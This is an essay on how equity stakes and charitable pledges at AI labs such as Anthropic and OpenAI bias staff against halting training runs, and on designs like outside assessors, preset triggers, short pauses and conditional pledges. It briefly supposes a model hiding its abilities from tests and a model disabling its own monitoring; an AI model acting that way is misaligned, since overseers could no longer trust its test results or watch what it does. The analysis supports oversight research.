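Anthropic's founders and many of its staff plan to give away much of their stock. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that all seven founders have pledged 80% of theirs, which was worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Does someone who plans to give the money away still have a conflict of interest?

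A founder who has pledged to give away stock still owns it for as long as he can change his mind. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. A founder with $19.9 billion of stock who keeps his promise would have about $4 billion left for himself. A 1% fall in the share price would then cost him $40 million instead of $199 million, and his chosen charities would lose the other $159 million.

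Anthropic gives employees a further reason to donate by matching their donations, and about half the staff take part. Canelakes reports that the company gives three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for every share pledged by newer employees. An employee wrote online that the match covers up to half of early employees' equity, but only up to a quarter of later employees' equity. Other shareholders bear the cost, as Weinberg describes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

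Suppose the researcher has $10 million of stock and pledges as much as the company will match.

| Cost of a 1% fall in the share price | To him | To his charities |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $100,000 | $0 |
| Newer employee, pledging a quarter | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Early employee, pledging half | $50,000 | $200,000 |

Pledging has cut what the early employee personally stands to lose from $10 million to $5 million. But his charities would get $20 million, so $25 million that he cares about now depends on the share price. If he cares about his charities as much as about himself, pledging has made a halt two and a half times as expensive for him.

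The Anthropic employee who explained the match, and who has made a legally binding pledge of half their own equity, thought a single pledge changes an employee's incentives very little. Other staff would give to similar causes, so an employee who cares about those causes already had nearly as strong an altruistic reason to want the company to succeed. This is probably right, but it makes the conflict larger, because the employee then has a reason to protect everyone's donations. Canelakes quotes an estimate that, at $95 a share, the employees' pledges, the company's matching shares and its charitable fund would together be worth about $156 billion. A halt that lowered the share price by 1% would take about $1.56 billion from charity.

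If charities could save a life for every $5,000, the lost $1.56 billion would have saved 312,000 people. A halt that lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 people on average, so a researcher who cared only about saving lives would let the run continue. He would halt it only if that lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 26,000. He might decide differently if he counted future generations, or if he expected the share price to recover before anyone sold. But this argument against a halt is unselfish, so it could persuade someone who would be ashamed to let a run continue for the sake of his own $100,000.

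The company's own fund creates a similar incentive. It began with 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set level. A director who wants to help the poor as much as possible therefore has a reason to want that value to reach the next level.

A gift ends this conflict only if the donor can't take it back and the charity sells the shares. A later halt would then cost the charity nothing, because it would already have the money. But many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as Pollard notes. Some shares will go into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors choose the recipients later. The law does not require these funds to pay out a minimum each year, so gifts may take a long time to reach working charities.

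Anthropic's founders can give away stock without giving up control. They jointly own a company that holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder keeps a say in how that company votes as long as they keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had when Anthropic went public, as Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

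This could be useful for halts, even though it might look like a way to avoid giving anything up. A founder who gave away 98% of his stock, to charities that sold it, would still have power over the company, but much less of his money would depend on its share price. He would not be fully disinterested, since the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million.

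## Designing halts that demand less of the individual

Even if AI developers paid their safety staff differently, most employees would still own stock, and anyone who called a halt could still annoy their manager. A developer can accept this and design halts that depend less on one person's courage.

### Decision-makers without stock

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give some power over the company to people who do not profit from it. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". They hold a special class of shares that pays them nothing but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. A fall in the share price therefore costs them nothing through the Trust and presumably doesn't affect any fee they receive.

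It is less clear what the trustees can stop. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, they can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. In the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that the trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and inferred that they would then act through the directors they elect. Neither account mentions a power to halt a training run directly.

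Those directors might not win the vote. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, the Trust controlled four of the seven board seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. If the three remaining Trust directors had wanted a halt and the other three directors had not, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken the tie, and he has about $19.9 billion of stock. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that companies often pay directors in stock, so the Trust's directors may own some too.

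Shareholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another forum post. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumes it is in the trust agreement, which is not public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the stock market listing to put more pressure on the arrangement.

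The trustees also have to find out that something is wrong. Anthropic sends them and the board a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outsiders review it. But the company's staff write these reports, and a training run could start and finish between two of them.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has clearer authority. Under agreements that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The agreements do not spell out the same power over training runs. The committee's chair sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but not on the company's board. The chair can attend the company board's meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive, so a concern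 that does not reach those directors may not reach the committee either.

OpenAI has said in the past that its independent directors hold no equity, but the Foundation received about 26% of the company in the 2025 restructuring. Even if later investment has diluted that stake, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation around $2 billion. Committee members who want the Foundation to do a lot of good have the same unselfish reason as Anthropic's donors to protect the valuation.

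Outside auditors could in principle avoid both problems. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027. The audits have no completion deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

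The accord does not give the auditors power to stop work. The companies' boards review the auditors' reports, as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg explained in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The companies also choose and hire the auditors, the same arrangement that made accountants depend on the clients they were checking. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditing firm could therefore assess safety controls that it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points out.

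*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November, which show what this kind of scrutiny might look like. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and the logs of the systems that monitor it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is sending a team of six for four months. The assessors can discover a problem even if every employee keeps quiet about it.

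Apollo's team has less freedom to use what employees tell it. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An employee could still use such a conversation to point the team towards the right records, which takes much less courage than calling a halt.

The four assessors also differ in how much they depend on OpenAI. METR has in the past refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reportedly turned down an offer to discuss a sale to OpenAI for more than $5 billion. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An assessor who hoped to be bought would have a financial interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, even without owning shares.

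Disinterested outsiders are the most direct remedy for biased belief, because they have no stock to distort how they read a test result. They still need the skill to read it, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. At present, the people with the best view of a training run cannot stop it, while those with some power to stop things mostly see what management shows them.

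### Halts that nobody has to volunteer

A company can also decide before training begins which test results will stop the run, so that the researcher only has to report a score. The researcher is then harder to accuse of overreacting, because the company chose the limit before anyone knew which project it would interrupt. OpenAI's safety framework contained such a rule when the company paused work on Astra. Anthropic also sets thresholds for what its models can do, but crossing one now requires extra safeguards, not necessarily a pause.

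Preset triggers help with biased belief as well as deterrence, since an employee who thinks a result is harmless still has to act on it. But the triggers don't remove the financial stake, which gives people a reason to want a lower score. Karnofsky felt that pressure at Anthropic when a bad finding would have forced the company to stop.

Staff who recheck failed safety tests but not passed ones make a halt less likely, even if nobody cheats and each recheck seems careful. Suppose a dangerous model fails a safety test 70% of the time, because results vary between attempts. If a single failure halts the run, the chance of a halt is 70%. But halting is expensive, so staff sensibly repeat the test to make sure, and halt only if the model fails again. This lowers the chance of a halt to 49%, and requiring a third failure lowers it to 34%.

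A company could prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and recording all of them, or by having an outsider such as METR run the test. Staff would still have some say over which tools the model gets during the test and how hard they try to bring out its abilities.

A trigger also works only for dangers that somebody foresaw. Our researcher suspects that his model has learned to hide what it can do. If he is right, a test of its abilities would give a misleadingly low score, and the trigger would not halt the run. The company would need a separate trigger for signs of concealment, which are much harder to quantify.

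A duty to halt covers more cases, because it relies on a person rather than a score. Under a right to halt, a researcher who stops a run has to explain why, while one who stays silent does not. Under a duty, a researcher who stops the run can tell annoyed colleagues that he had no choice, and one who ignores a warning sign may have to explain that later.

It can change the financial calculation too. In the earlier example, the risk of dismissal for calling a halt cost him $200,000 on average. If hiding a worrying result carried the same risk, the two risks would cancel out, and his only financial reason to keep quiet would be the $100,000 he would lose from the lower share price.

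An employee who must halt any run he believes is dangerous no longer has that duty once he has persuaded himself that the run is safe. The duty can instead be tied to particular signs, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, so that it applies whatever he believes. The drawback is that people may then halt work just to protect themselves, or avoid looking at results that would oblige them to act.

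### Short pauses, secret votes and conditional pledges

Employees need less motive to halt work when halting costs less. Suppose anyone working on a training run could pause it for two days, after which it would resume unless reviewers extended the pause. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $62 million a day on computing. Even if the pause wasted all the computing for both days, the loss would be around 0.008% of a $1.5 trillion company's value, or $820 for a researcher with $10 million of stock. The actual loss would be lower, because one run does not use every computer, and engineers can save a run's progress and use the machines for other work. Similarly, Havinga's water crews stopped readily because someone could finish the job later.

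Someone whose stock has biased his judgement might still be willing to call a short pause. Suppose pausing to investigate would lower the chance of a company-destroying accident by 1 in 1,000, but he thinks it would lower it by only 1 in 10,000. A halt that costs 1% of the company's value would look far too expensive to him. The two-day pause is worth its cost if it lowers the chance by about 1 in 12,000 or more, so he should still favour it. But if he sees no danger at all, he will think any pause is too expensive, however short.

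People might call too many pauses. If 1% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees each paused the same run for two days once a year, and no two pauses overlapped, the run would be stopped for 106 days. If only the 200 people closest to the run could pause it, the same rate would stop it for four days. The company could also require new evidence before anyone paused a run twice over the same concern.

Two days may be too short to investigate, and reviewers who own company stock could approve the run without proper scrutiny. A short pause therefore mainly gives someone else time to make a better decision.

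A secret vote removes a different deterrent, the fear of being identified. The company could ask everyone working on a run, at fixed points, whether it should continue, so nobody would have to raise the subject. In the experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, the prospect of being judged discouraged reporting when the public could not see the harm. Secrecy should therefore help in the researcher's situation, though it would also deny him any credit. Anthropic staff can already report possible breaches of the company's safety commitments anonymously, but that is not the same as voting to stop a run.

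Votes are hard to keep secret in a team of five, because a manager can probably guess who voted no. Voting also cannot correct a bias that all the voters share.

With a conditional pledge, each person promises to support a halt only if enough colleagues do the same. Suppose ten researchers can see the test results, and a halt takes effect once four have pledged. The system keeps the pledges secret until then, so a researcher who pledges alone loses nothing.

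Each of the ten has $10 million of stock, $4 million of it unvested, and the halt would lower the share price by 1%. Assume a 5% chance that the company retaliates by dismissing one of the people who joined, chosen roughly at random.

| Researchers who join | Each one's risk of dismissal | Expected loss of unvested stock | Loss from the lower share price | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
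| 4 | 1.25% | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |

When more employees pledge to halt work, each takes less of the blame, but the share price still falls by the same amount. Each person's total loss is therefore at least $100,000, however many people pledge.

A researcher who thinks a halt is a bad deal will still think so if his own pledge is unlikely to be decisive, because the low odds reduce his expected loss and the expected benefit by the same proportion. If there is a one in four chance that exactly three colleagues have pledged, his pledge costs him only $25,000 on average through the share price, but it also has only a one in four chance of preventing the harm.

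Conditional pledges reduce the temptation to wait for someone else to act, and they make it harder to dismiss an objection as one person's eccentricity. They work poorly when only one specialist understands the problem. A company could address this by letting one person pause a run for two days but requiring four people for a two-week pause.

### Keeping everyone else on side

Employees whose work would stop can also prevent a halt, even if the decision isn't theirs. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post written after OpenAI's staff brought Sam Altman back, describes how. Those who make models more powerful tend to have high status and long-standing connections, so they could rally the rest of the company against a pause. They could also take what they know to a competitor, which would bring it closer to the dangerous level of capability that had caused the pause.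 A company that expects this has a strong reason never to pause.

The post's remedy is to make a pause bearable for these people. The company would warn staff if a pause was likely within the next year, perhaps using an internal prediction market to estimate the chance. It would keep a current plan for moving people to other projects, and offer unhappy employees paid leave, for several years if necessary.

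Paid leave would be expensive, but far less expensive than the halt itself. Keeping 500 researchers on leave for a year at $850,000 each, roughly the pay that one forum reader estimated, would cost $425 million. That is about 2.5% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter, whereas a 1% fall in its share price takes $15 billion off the company's value. Leave might not keep the most ambitious researchers, though. California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and someone who wants to build the most powerful model may not want to spend two years on leave.

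Giving people other work during a halt is probably better. One commenter proposed that every employee have a "pause role", a project or team they would join if training stopped, but was unsure how well this would work because the useful projects would depend on what had caused the pause. Another thought reassigning people would be easier than it sounds, since software companies reorganise all the time and the people who keep the servers running don't much care what the servers are used for. Researchers who moved to safety work could also help end the pause sooner.

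During a halt, a company could keep selling its existing models and developing narrower ones, such as systems that predict the shapes of proteins. That would protect its revenue and give staff work. But a forum writer doubted that this would satisfy investors, because they have paid for the prospect of much more powerful AI.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, insider trading rules prevent an employee who is warned early that a pause is likely from selling his stock until the company announces it. He would have months to worry about the price without being able to sell. To spare him that, the company would have to warn investors at the same time.

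The most pessimistic commenter thought that a lone pause would fail anyway, because the company would give away its lead while paying its staff to do nothing, and rivals could train new researchers or replace them with AI. Of the proposed remedies, only the post's suggestion that companies agree to pause together addresses this. The author admitted to knowing almost nothing about how these companies work internally. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks and left staff plenty of other work to do, so they are weak evidence of whether staff would accept a stop of a year or more.

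Another forum suggestion, which would cost almost nothing, is to explain to each new employee in person that the company plans to pause AI development at some point, and that their equity might then lose much of its value. The warning would not protect the equity's value, but people often resent a loss less if they expected it. A recruit who had been counting on the money might sell stock earlier, avoid a large mortgage or turn down the job. Over several years, the staff would include more people who could accept a halt.

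This works only if the warning is true. In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. Since February 2026 the company has no longer had a firm commitment to pause, so it could hardly tell recruits that pausing is the default plan. People may also forget a warning they heard in their first week if nobody acts on it for years.

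This kind of preparation mostly removes the disapproval of colleagues. It makes a halt easier to call once somebody thinks one is needed, but it does not help a researcher recognize the need.

### Rewards for justified halts

A company could go further and pay people who halt work for good reason. In the earlier example, the researcher expects to lose $300,000 by acting alone. If a panel judged half of all halts justified, a reward of $600,000 would cover his loss on average. The panel should judge whether the halt was reasonable on the evidence available that day.

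A reward of that size would tempt other people much more than it tempted him. The same 1% fall and 5% risk of dismissal would cost a new employee with $50,000 of stock, all unvested, only $3,000 on average, so she could profit from calling a halt even if she thought the panel had a 1 in 100 chance of agreeing. The company could limit this by making the reward proportional to what the person stood to lose, but it would then pay the most to its richest employees.

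Large rewards can also change how managers behave. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a mathematical model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, and decides whether to tell a worker. The worker can then fix the defect or report it to an outside authority. When the reward for reporting is moderate, managers share what they know, and workers fix most defects and sometimes report one. When the reward is very large, workers would rather report a defect than fix it. Managers expect this and stop telling them about defects.

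A bigger reward can produce fewer reports, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 defects. With a moderate reward, managers tell workers about all of them, and the workers fix 85 and report 15. With a huge reward, managers tell workers about only 10, and the workers report all 10. Reports fall from 15 to 10, and the workers don't know about the other 90 defects, which remain unfixed.

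Zheng and Nan did not test their theoretical model on real companies. It also concerns reports to outsiders, which a manager has more reason to fear than an internal pause. But a manager whose training run is behind schedule might well prefer that fewer people saw the test results, especially if one of them could earn $600,000 by stopping the run. It would be difficult to keep the results from the risk evaluators, who produce many of them, but much easier to keep them from other staff. A company that relied on rewards would therefore need to guarantee staff access to the results.

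A reward might weaken biased belief a little, since it would give researchers a financial reason to look for problems alongside their existing one to overlook them. The effect would probably be small, because the agents in the bargaining experiments stayed biased even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. A smaller sum, along with a promise that nobody loses unvested stock for calling a halt in good faith, would remove most of the personal penalty without making it worthwhile to call a halt for the money.

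### How the designs compare

| Design | Main cost | Likely abuse | Does it reduce deterrence? | Does it reduce biased belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers without stock | Fees, and the risk of leaks | Management chooses them or limits what they see | Yes, if they can learn of problems without insiders | Yes, if they see the raw results |
| Preset triggers and duties | Halts over results that turn out to be harmless | Staff repeat or soften the tests | Yes | Partly, for dangers listed in advance |
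| Short pauses, votes and pledges | At most about $62 million a day for a short pause at Anthropic | Repeated or frivolous pauses | Yes for blame, but for the share price only if the halt is short | Slightly, if pausing is very cheap |
| Preparing the rest of the staff | Salaries for people on leave or in other roles | Staff use the warning to leave for a rival | Only the fear of colleagues' anger | No |
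| Rewards | The rewards, and false alarms | Speculative halts, and managers who hide results | Yes | Perhaps slightly |

Preparing staff and warning recruits require few resources and are hard to abuse, so a developer has little reason not to do both. But they would achieve very little without other measures. Large rewards look like the worst option because they attract the wrong people and could make information harder to get.

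Short pauses can partly make up for the weaknesses of outside review and triggers, the designs that deal with biased belief. Outside reviewers need someone to tell them where to look, and a two-day pause lets a researcher do that without having to prove that the run is dangerous. People are tempted to skew results to avoid a trigger that leads to a long stop, but much less so when it leads only to a short pause and an outside review. With these designs combined, the researcher would need only enough doubt to ask for a review, and people without stock would decide whether the run should stay stopped for months.
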